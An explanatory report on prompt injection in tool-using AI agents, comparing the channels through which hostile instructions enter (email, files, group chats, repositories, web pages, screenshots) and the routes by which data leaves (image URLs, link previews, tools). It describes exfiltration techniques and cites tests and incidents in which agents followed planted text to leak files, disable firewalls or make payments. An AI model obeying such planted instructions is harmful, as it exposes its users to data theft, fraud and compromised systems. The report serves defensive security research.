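# Which input and output channels carry the most risk in tool-using AI systems

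## How data enters and leaves a tool-using AI system

A tool-using AI system is a language model and the software that connects it to the outside world. The model takes in text (and, in many products, images) and produces text. The software searches the web, reads a mailbox, opens files, runs code or sends messages at the model's request. Developers call a model an agent when it works in a loop, calling such tools and reading their results until a task is done.

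*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces the security problem to the design of agents. A simple language model takes one input and produces one output, so filters on those two channels cover it. An agent keeps information between turns, plans several steps ahead, and operates browsers, file systems and payment services. Each of these capabilities also gives an attacker more to exploit.

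A channel is a route by which content reaches the model or leaves the system. Different formats count as separate channels even when they arrive together, as the body of an email and its PDF attachment do. Hostile instructions can enter through one channel, and private data can leave through another to someone with no right to it. Security researchers call the second step exfiltration. The full chain occurs in products that companies use every day. The Next Web cites EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in 2025. Zero-click means that the victim only had to use the assistant normally. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) describes three more zero-click chains in the same product, each of which began with an email.

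### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request. A mail assistant with tools goes through much the same steps when an office worker asks it to summarise the day's email.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt opens with a system message, a list of available tools and the developer's instructions, followed by descriptions of the working environment and finally the user's request. Many of these items have a role that indicates how much weight the model should give them. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Everything the model reads at a given step is its context.

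The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call containing the mail tool's name and arguments such as today's date. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The context now contains the text of every message the tool returned, whoever wrote it. The model may then request an attachment or a calendar entry, and those results are added to the context in the same way. The loop stops when the model writes a message for the user instead of another tool call.

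Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, and the worker's next question is added after the full history. A hostile email from the first step therefore stays in the context during later steps that have nothing to do with email, at least until the software condenses a long history to save space.

The system's output includes tool calls as well as the closing message. Tool calls can change files or send requests before the worker reads that message, and the limits on them may differ from tool to tool. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) covers only the built-in tool that runs commands. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to a model, must enforce their own limits.

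Then the chat window displays the summary. Models commonly write in markdown, plain-text markup that the window turns into headings, links and images. The markup for an image gives a web address, and the window requests the picture from that address immediately, without a click. Because of this automatic fetch, just displaying an answer can send data out of the system.

### Why the model takes in instructions and data together

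Older software can keep commands separate from the data they work on. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses databases as a comparison. For decades, attackers typed database commands into web forms and got the database to run them. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never interpret the visitor's text as a command.

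Language models have no equivalent. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, and that nothing in this process marks some tokens as orders and others as data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". In the email example, the model receives the worker's request and a stranger's message as parts of one sequence.

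In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in outside content, and a model that reads them may obey them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can influence the score by hiding an instruction in the CV, without having access to the system. Direct prompt injection differs in that the attacker is the person typing.

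The planted text can sit almost anywhere. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists web pages, documents, emails, database entries, tool outputs and the replies of third-party services. In an explanation of its own defences, Microsoft adds images, audio and video for models that accept them, and notes that the attack works even with a plain text file.

The software labels each part of the prompt by role, such as a user's request or a tool result. These labels help, but they are only further input to the model, and nothing forces the model to act on them. David C of the NCSC describes both training models to rank instructions above data and marking which passages are data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He proposes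 treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider may always be able to manipulate it into using on the outsider's behalf.

A successful injection does not always do damage. Microsoft observes that people put text into a prompt to influence the answer, and it counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. The damage therefore depends largely on what the system can send out.

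### How a web address carries data, and who requests it

A web address can hold almost any text after the site's name, such as a search term or an order number, and software that requests the address sends all of that text to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request. If an attacker runs the site, and a planted instruction gets the model to request an address containing a line from a private email, the attacker can read that line in the site's log. This works even if the site returns nothing and the assistant's answer doesn't mention the email.

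Some component still has to make the request, and which one it is decides what can stop it.

Data may leave through the user's browser when the browser automatically fetches an image. The usual control is a content security policy, a web page's rule for which sites the browser may load images and other resources from. Microsoft applied one to Bing Chat in May 2023 to stop images from loading in general, after a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who describes this in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

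A content security policy restricts only the browser, so it doesn't apply to requests made by the company's own server. SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Varonis found and Microsoft patched in June 2026, depended in part on this limitation. According to TechRadar, the researchers bypassed the policy through a server-side request forgery in Bing, a type of flaw that lets an outsider choose an address for a company's server to request.

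Link previews in messaging apps are a less obvious way for data to leave the system. Many people now talk to agents through Slack or Telegram, which fetch the title and picture for any link posted in a chat. In an ordinary chat window, data in a link is sent only when the user clicks it. The security firm PromptArmor warns that with previews on, the app requests the link as soon as the agent's message arrives. To prevent this, software that posts a message to Slack can turn off previews for that message, as Willison (2024) noted, crediting Rehberger.

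Finally, the agent may have its own tool for opening web pages. The tool can work without a chat window or browser policy, so the check has to be in the tool or the network around it. Anthropic built a check into the fetch tool of its Claude assistant. According to Willison, the tool opens addresses that the user entered or that the companion search tool returned, and refuses those that the model composed.

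### The conditions for theft and the ways out

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, uses "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together expose a system to data theft: it has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Where all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction to collect the data and send it out.

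The mail assistant meets the first two conditions with a single tool, because an inbox holds both the worker's correspondence and anything strangers send. A function for sending replies may meet the third, as may even a chat window that loads images. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself. It could read private repositories and public issue reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes.

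Removing any one condition therefore prevents the theft. Willison thinks the outbound channel is generally the easiest to remove, and reports that almost all the vendors whose products had such flaws fixed them by blocking it. When researchers showed the makers of the code editor Cursor an attack through a support ticket in 2025, they instead advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison considers that hard to do, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. His argument seems sound for email, since a mailbox that accepted no mail from strangers would be much less useful.

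The trifecta covers only data theft. Microsoft also describes assistants that an attacker could trick into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues or into running commands. Neither attack requires private data to leave the system, so an agent may be dangerous without meeting all three of Willison's conditions.

Microsoft distinguishes four kinds of data exfiltration. In the first, the browser sends the data when it loads an image. In the second, a link carries the data in the same way, but the user has to click it. In the third, the model sends the data through a tool it may legitimately use, such as one that writes to a public code repository. The fourth is a covert channel, in which the tool call contains no private data, but an outsider can observe whether the call took place and learn a single bit from that. Such a channel is slow but hard to rule out, because any visible side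 effect of a tool might serve as one.

These kinds describe the form of the output, but the same output can behave differently in different applications. A link that sends data only when clicked in a chat window sends it automatically in a messaging app that previews links. One product can also have several exits. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists an image address, a link to a saved file, and code as the exits the three attack chains used. Microsoft closed them between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks that had used them.

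### Questions for comparing channels

Five questions bring out how much risk a channel carries.

Channels differ in who can write to them. Anyone who knows an address can send an email, whereas an internal file may be open only to colleagues. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. Some channels that look internal are also open to outsiders. For example, many companies automatically turn incoming support emails into tickets, so a stranger can add text to the ticket system.

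Researchers measure how often a model follows planted instructions by its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses 20 scenarios, each pairing a normal task with a planted instruction aimed at a particular target, such as an email address or a file path. The researchers checked by hand that the planted action differed from the one that completes the task. A study that counts any deviation from the user's request would get different rates from the same model. Chu, who surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks spread over several sessions, for instance through an agent's long-term memory, so readers can infer little about such attacks from published rates.

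When data can leave only after a click, the victim has a chance to stop the leak, and official severity scores reflect this. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak received a base score of 6.5 out of 10 because it needed one click, even though Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

Users may not see what enters or leaves the system. An attacker can hide text from people in content the model still reads, and requests that send data out can run in the background. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) got a test agent to send out private context through web requests while its final answer looked harmless, so a user who judged by the answer alone could not have noticed the leak.

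Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. A classifier that looks for planted instructions is probabilistic. Content security policies and allowlists, which block all destinations except approved ones, are deterministic. Willison considers even a 95 per cent detection rate a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through. But a deterministic rule can also fail to close a channel if its coverage is incomplete or its implementation is faulty. In SearchLeak, the request went out through a server that the browser's policy did not govern. In ReLeak, AIAIAI.FYI notes, a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed.

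## Instructions in web pages, email, chat and code repositories

Comparing inbound channels fairly requires sending hostile instructions to the same agent through all of them. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran such a test on OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines and connect to their email, chat apps and files. The researchers considered many earlier tests too small, too dependent on simulated services or limited to a few channels. For example, a simulated mailbox can record that an agent tried to send an email, but it may not show whether a real account would have delivered it.

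The researchers therefore put OpenClaw on a rented server with a live browser, a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The accounts were real, but the researchers controlled all of them. They also gave the agent a folder of invented personal files that it could leak, including a bank statement and a list of investments. The agent could run commands, send email to outsiders and transfer cryptocurrency. This setup met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

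### The LivePI test cases

The attacker in these tests has one of five goals. Two involve stealing data, by getting the agent to find wallet files and email what it finds to an outsider, or to send an outsider a summary of the inbox. The other three are to get the agent to switch off the firewall and automatic security updates, to download and run a stranger's script, and to send cryptocurrency to a stranger.

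Zhao and colleagues count seven channels: group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack; email; a file on the agent's own machine; a public code repository; and a Gist, a simple public GitHub page that in this test was made to look like a programming tutorial.

For email, the local file and the Gist, the researchers wrote each of the five goals in ten ways, such as a last item on an ordinary checklist or a forged record of approval, which gives 50 cases per channel. In each of the three group chat apps, they posted each goal as a plain message to the agent, which adds 15 cases. The last four cases use the repository, for a total of 169.

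An attack counted as a success if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Another language model, GPT-5.3, judged this from the record of each run. For goals that leave traces, the researchers also checked outgoing email, wallet transactions or security settings. They acknowledge that the judge could be biased, especially since one of the tested models belongs to the same family.

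The attack success rates for the five models were as follows:

| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Gist (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
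| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

For every model, attacks succeeded far more often through group chat and repositories than through the other channels. The order of the other channels depended on the model. Attacks through the Gist failed every time with four models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they succeeded more often than attacks through email. The local file tied with the Gist for the lowest success rate with Claude Opus 4.6, but was an effective channel with GLM-5. The researchers note that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer, so small differences mean little. For instance, the 2 per cent success rate for email with Claude Opus 4.6 is one success in 50 cases.

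### Why every group-chat attack succeeded

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all but one of the email attacks but none of the group-chat attacks. The other four models also failed every group-chat case, so Zhao and colleagues suspected that the cause lay partly in the software around the models, and they looked for it in OpenClaw's code.

They traced the problem to the role labels in OpenClaw's prompts. When the agent fetches an email or a web page, the software adds the text to the prompt as a tool result. But it adds group chat messages under the user role, which is also the label for the owner's requests. The model therefore has no reliable way to tell a stranger's message in a WhatsApp group from an order by the owner, and if it has learned to follow the user, it will tend to follow the stranger too.

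OpenClaw's default settings make this easy to exploit because they let anyone in a group address the agent. The attack also worked from an account that had never been paired with OpenClaw and could not message the agent outside the group. OpenClaw restricts some tools based on ownership, but the researchers found that these restrictions are not enough by themselves because the stranger's message still influences the model's decisions. The missing control is a label identifying the sender of each message to the model. The researchers also built a separate defence that includes a check on each tool call before it runs. In a rerun with GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence stopped all the LivePI attacks.

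The diagnosis is convincing, but it comes from reading the code. Zhao and colleagues call the label "one principal proximate cause" and report no test in which they changed only the label. The chat attacks could also succeed more often because the attacker addresses the agent directly and the owner has not given it a competing task. In the email cases, the model comes across the instruction while working on something else. The chat attacks therefore more closely resemble direct prompt injection, except that the person typing has no right to give the agent orders.

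The 100 per cent therefore reflects OpenClaw's handling of group chats more than chat as a channel. An agent that marked messages from other group members as outside content might do much better on the same 15 cases. The results were identical for five models, which suggests that a better model is unlikely to help much until OpenClaw's developers add such marking.

### What the owner asked for, and what a repository can run

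Emails, local files and Gists all enter the prompt as tool results, so the role label cannot explain the differences among them. The owner's request may explain some of those differences. In the email cases, the owner asks the agent to check the latest five emails and reply. In the local-file cases, the owner asks it to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the attacker has added to that list. An agent that carries out the planted item is doing roughly what the owner asked, which could be why the local file was a more effective attack channel than email for four of the five models.

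But the owner makes a similar request in the Gist cases, to read a tutorial and follow its steps, and the Gist was the weakest attack channel for most models. Perhaps an instruction to forward someone's inbox looks more out of place in a programming tutorial than in a list of office chores. The experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the request, the surrounding text and the channel all change together.

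A channel with a low success rate per attempt, such as email, can still carry considerable risk if repeated attempts take little effort. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 20 per cent chance per email would have about an even chance of at least one success after three emails. At 2 per cent, it would take about 35. Attackers would usually need more than this in practice, because a model that refuses one message will probably refuse similar ones.

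Attacks through repositories work differently. In LivePI, the attacker's repository contains a software package with harmful code that runs when the agent imports the package. The attacker only has to get the model to use the package. Zhao and colleagues point out that filtering text for planted instructions doesn't help, because the attack takes control by running code.

All four repository cases succeeded with four of the models, and two succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6. LivePI presents these results as a warning about severity and cautions against reading them as an estimate of how common such failures are. Even if the four cases were a random sample of repository attacks, a success in every case would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 40 per cent. LivePI's repository cases test only code, but repositories can also contain written instructions, such as the public issue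 reports in Willison's GitHub example.

### How an overall rate hides the channels

Every case has equal weight in the bottom row of the table. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attacks succeeded in 15 group-chat cases, 17 local-file cases, 10 email cases and 4 repository cases, and in none of the Gist cases. That makes 46 out of 169 cases, or 27.2 per cent.

One could just as well weight the five channel groups equally. The average of 100, 34, 20, 100 and 0 is 50.8 per cent, nearly twice as high. For Claude Opus 4.6, equal weighting raises the rate from 10.7 per cent (18 successes in 169 cases) to 30.4 per cent, the average of 100, 0, 2, 50 and 0. Counting WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack as separate channels, as LivePI does to reach seven, raises it to 50.3 per cent with the same test results.

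An overall rate is a weighted average, in which each channel's success rate is multiplied by that channel's share of the cases:

overall rate = (share of channel 1 × rate of channel 1) + (share of channel 2 × rate of channel 2) + …

In LivePI, email, the local file and the Gist make up 150 of the 169 cases, or 89 per cent. Attacks through these channels mostly failed, so the overall success rate is low. Group chat, where every attack succeeded, makes up 9 per cent of cases, and repositories make up 2 per cent. These shares depend on how many ways of writing an instruction the researchers used in each channel, not on how often an agent in normal use would meet an attack there.

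Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most vulnerable of the five models and Claude Opus 4.6 the least, and the full order happens to be the same whether cases or channel groups count equally. The average is still a poor guide to choosing a model, because the gap between models depends on which channels the agent uses. If a company keeps its agent out of group chats and away from unknown repositories, the choice matters a great deal. On the remaining 150 cases, attackers succeeded once with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28 times with GLM-5. The choice makes no difference to a company that uses its agent only in open group chats, where every model failed every case.

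The overall rate also doesn't show what needs fixing. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat, and a developer could address those in OpenClaw's code without changing the model.

The right weights depend on the agent. The most useful ones would be the numbers of hostile instructions it is likely to encounter through each channel. LivePI does not measure these numbers, and outsiders can hardly count them in private channels such as email and chat, which are harder to search than public web pages.

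### Injections on real web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for planted instructions. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and technical documentation about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped similar matches, reviewed them partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions to an AI system. These were on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, across 285 hosts.

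The researchers found another 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. These additional instances help describe what such instructions look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched both services for pages that already contained the phrases.

Eight in a million is a lower bound. The search could miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English and text inside images. Common Crawl also contains little from sites that require a login, and the search would have missed instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

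Site operators put 80.6 per cent of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that outside contributors publish on a platform, such as job adverts. User posts, including blog and forum comments, made up only 1.8 per cent but appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts. So an agent that trusts a page because a reputable company runs the site could still read a stranger's instruction there.

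### What the planted instructions aim at

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by purpose and allowed an instruction to have more than one. The largest category, with 8,894 instances, is meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce useless output. In 4,093 instances, the purpose is to protect content, for example by forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. In 3,096 instances, the purpose is to detect bots by requesting something that a human visitor would never do, so doing it reveals that the visitor is a bot.

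Attempts to gain an advantage are less common. The researchers counted 1,521 instructions that promote a product, a website or a person, including 48 that recommend a job candidate to software that screens applications. Only 13 instructions, on ten hosts, are requests for secrets or for the system's own configuration text. In 2,632 cases the instruction is for the model to abandon its task, but the reason is unclear.

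Most of this is a dispute between site owners and the companies whose software collects their pages. Many of these instances would not count as vulnerabilities under Microsoft's test of security impact. For example, a nonsensical summary is a nuisance, but it doesn't give an attacker anyone's private data.

Human visitors would rarely notice the instructions. About 70 per cent are in parts of a page or server response that a browser never displays, such as metadata. Including text hidden by page styling raises the share to 87 per cent. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection in that copy.

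The wording is repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95 per cent of all instances. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these templates, which is probably too optimistic. They found the instances by searching for known phrases, so their collection was bound to contain familiar wording. An attacker who avoids those phrases would escape both their search and a filter built from its results.

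### How often models follow them

To test whether the instructions have any effect, Khodayari and colleagues randomly sampled 100 different injections and took one page containing each. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and always asked for a summary. They then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

The formats match common ways an agent's software might pass on a page. Plain text has all the markup removed. HTML is the page's source code, including comments and other parts that visitors don't see. The raw response adds the technical headers that the server sends with the page. A snapshot is a structured description of the page as a browser renders it.

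| Format | Model followed the instruction | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of HTML markup, which can show a model that a sentence is inside a comment or hidden by the page's styling. Either is a reason for suspicion. Without the markup, the sentence looks like any other part of the article. A developer who strips the markup to save space may therefore make the agent easier to manipulate.

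The rates for HTML and raw responses are also low because these formats are much longer, and some models could not take in the whole input. A run that fails this way counts as one in which the model did not follow the instruction, even though it produced no usable summary. A quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error, so part of the apparent resistance is failure to read the page rather than caution.

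Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate from 1.1 to about 1.4 per cent for HTML and from 0.2 to about 0.3 per cent for raw responses, both still well below the rate for plain text. However, the failures were not random, because small models had the most trouble with long inputs. These models were also the easiest to manipulate when the input was short enough, following 8 per cent of the instructions in plain text. The failed runs may therefore have been the ones in which an attack was most likely to work. If a developer replaced such a model with one that could process longer pages but was just as easy to manipulate, the measured attack success rate could rise.

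The plain-text result may have the opposite error. Server headers are not part of a page's text, so a model sees an instruction in a header only when it receives the raw response. If the sample included such instructions, the models could not have followed them in the other three formats, and 3.9 per cent understates how often they obey instructions they have read.

Closed-weight models pointed out the injections in 25.1 per cent of runs, and small open-weight models did so in 4.8 per cent. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

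None of these percentages is directly comparable with LivePI's. The models in the web study had no tools and a single harmless task, and the instructions were whatever site owners had written. Zhao and colleagues chose their ten ways of writing an instruction from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, and aimed them at goals such as stealing files. Khodayari and colleagues say they did not measure whether influencing the summary would also affect an agent's later actions.

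With that caution, the figures allow a rough estimate for ordinary browsing. If 8 in a million pages held an instruction, and an agent reading random pages as plain text followed 3.9 per cent of those instructions, it would follow one about every three million pages. But agents read the pages a search returns, not random ones, and an attacker can try to influence the search results.

### What criminals have planted, and whether it worked

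Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for signs of real attacks and published the results in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, and text meant to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some tried to get an agent to delete files. Google thought these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and it did not find a significant number of attacks using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

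Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* drew on Google's work and a report by the security firm Forcepoint, and described an open web that is slowly filling with traps for AI agents. Google's own account is more restrained, although Google also expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

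Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two clearly criminal campaigns. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library, and its operators had raised its search ranking. Hidden text presented a three-dollar licence key as the solution to a programming error, and the site accepted payment by card or in cryptocurrency. In the other, a website imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and used hidden text to try to make AI systems recommend it as the genuine site.

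Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and tested it with 26 models. The test used no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the DeBank imitation when it could also see the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when there was no other source.

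Zscaler writes that this demonstrates "measurable real-world impact", but the payments happened in its own sandbox, and there is little evidence from outside it. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but only in larger amounts than the website requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. There could still be victims, since card payments would not show up in the wallet. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent was deceived, because the site was also trying to cheat human programmers.

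Accounts of the case differ in how well they preserve this distinction. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, made clear that the models had failed in Zscaler's sandboxed tests. SC Media reported that nobody had paid the requested amount into the wallet. It also quoted Amit Banker, a Zscaler research director, who suspects that the attackers kept the price low to stay within typical agents' spending limits. If so, a spending limit would cap the loss from one payment but not prevent the payment.

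*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident database, says that the websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments and that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. An AI system generated this summary, and the OECD states that such entries do not represent its official views. Zscaler's research, the original source, documents websites with hidden prompts and a laboratory test, but no such loss. Incident counts based on the database would therefore include a theft that the research does not document.

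Criminals are also selling tools for planting instructions. The security firm Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports advertisements on closed forums for tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at about 150 dollars a month. Calendar invitations could become a channel of their own, because a mail program may add an invitation to the calendar before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarises the week will then read it.

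*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought this research to a wider readership in August 2026. Proofpoint is more cautious than that headline, which suggests that criminals have already changed their methods. The company calls the tools experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs as the seller intends. It adds that the great majority of reports about such attacks still come from research and speculation. The advertisements are good evidence that someone expects to find buyers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

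Some attackers have already used planted text in live operations to influence AI systems that decide whether something is dangerous. Proofpoint cites a case from *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A scam page contained instructions intended to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put text into a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code. Blocking these systems' outbound channels would not help, because the attacker needs only a wrong verdict.

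For email, the evidence of harm is similarly limited. The phishing emails that Barracuda reported show that attackers already write for AI assistants as well as for people, but they do not prove that any assistant obeyed the instructions. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection as of May 2026.

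The small number of known victims has at least two possible explanations. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to target AI systems while deceiving people still works so well. In that case, the number of attacks should grow as agents gain access to more money and data. Victims may also fail to notice attacks, since an agent can send out private data and still give its user a normal answer, as Lan and colleagues found with their test agent. Some of the harm would then have already happened, and searching web pages for planted text would not reveal it.

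## Instructions in images and screenshots

The phrase searches by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google could not find instructions inside pictures because an image file stores the colours of pixels. Any words in the picture become characters only when a program or model reads them, so a filter that checks text on its way to the model has no characters to check in the image.

### How an agent comes to read images

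Users upload photographs, scans and screenshots and ask questions about them. An agent that fetches a web page or opens a document may also receive the images in it. Some agents operate a computer or phone through screenshots. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and a new screenshot shows the result. Such an agent receives an email as an image, whereas a mail tool would return it as text.

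The software can pass an image straight to the model or first run text recognition, which turns a picture of writing into characters. The recognized words enter the context as ordinary text, and the model may not be able to tell that they came from a picture.

A developer could also use text recognition to extract the text in an image for a filter to check. Text recognition would have to find all the text the model can read, including text too faint for most people to notice. It would still miss images that attack a model without words. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compute pictures that look like ordinary adverts but push a web agent towards an action the attacker chose. This requires full access to a model's internals, so the researchers worked with openly published models.

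### Barely visible text in the Comet browser

Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, has a built-in AI assistant. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, described an attack through this feature in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

In one demonstration, an attacker's web page contained instructions in text so faint that a person would hardly see it. When the user took a screenshot of the page, the Comet browser extracted the text and passed it to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions, using the browser's tools.

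The requests came from the assistant, which works inside the user's browser and can access any account the user is signed in to. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that rule gives no protection here because the assistant acts with the user's permissions. The system had no control separating the user's words from the words in the screenshot. OpenClaw had a similar fault in group chats, where it labelled strangers' messages as requests from the owner.

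Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib do not mention a fix or a reply from Perplexity. They suspect that Comet used text recognition, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, Comet converted the instruction in the image to text before passing it to the model.

### Browser agents and computer-use agents in VPI-Bench

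The Comet case shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often one would work. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 306 test cases. Each case puts an attacker's instruction on the screen, either in a pop-up on an imitation of Amazon, Booking.com or BBC News, or in a message on an imitation of Messenger or an email service. Most of the attacker's goals are to leak private data, change something on the user's system, or both.

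The researchers tested browser agents, which work only inside a web browser, and computer-use agents, which control the whole machine, including files and the command line. The computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's software, which relies on screenshots, and the browser agents ran on an open-source package called Browser Use. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded agreed with human labels 95 per cent of the time.

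The table gives attack success rates for four of the eight combinations of agent and model:

| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
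| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates for computer use partly to Anthropic's training of the model against injections and partly to an extra protective layer in the software. Training cannot explain the gap between the two rows for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because the model is the same, but the extra layer might. However, the two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, 219 for computer use and 87 for browsers, and the browser agent did better on Messenger.

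The browser results are also weak evidence about images. The planted text was visible on the screen, but it was also in the page's HTML, where a browser agent could read it as text. DeepSeek-V3, one of the six models the researchers ran as browser agents, does not accept images, yet attacks on it succeeded in 75 to 83 per cent of the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC cases.

The computer-use rows are therefore the better measure of how well attacks through images work, and their results vary widely. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resisted every attack on the BBC page, but about half of those on Messenger succeeded. Cao and colleagues point out that the BBC task was only to summarise the news, and that a pop-up with instructions looks out of place on that site.

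In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a browser agent, attempted the attacker's task in 97 per cent of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails and in 17 per cent when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so the agent may have treated an instruction to send another as part of the task.

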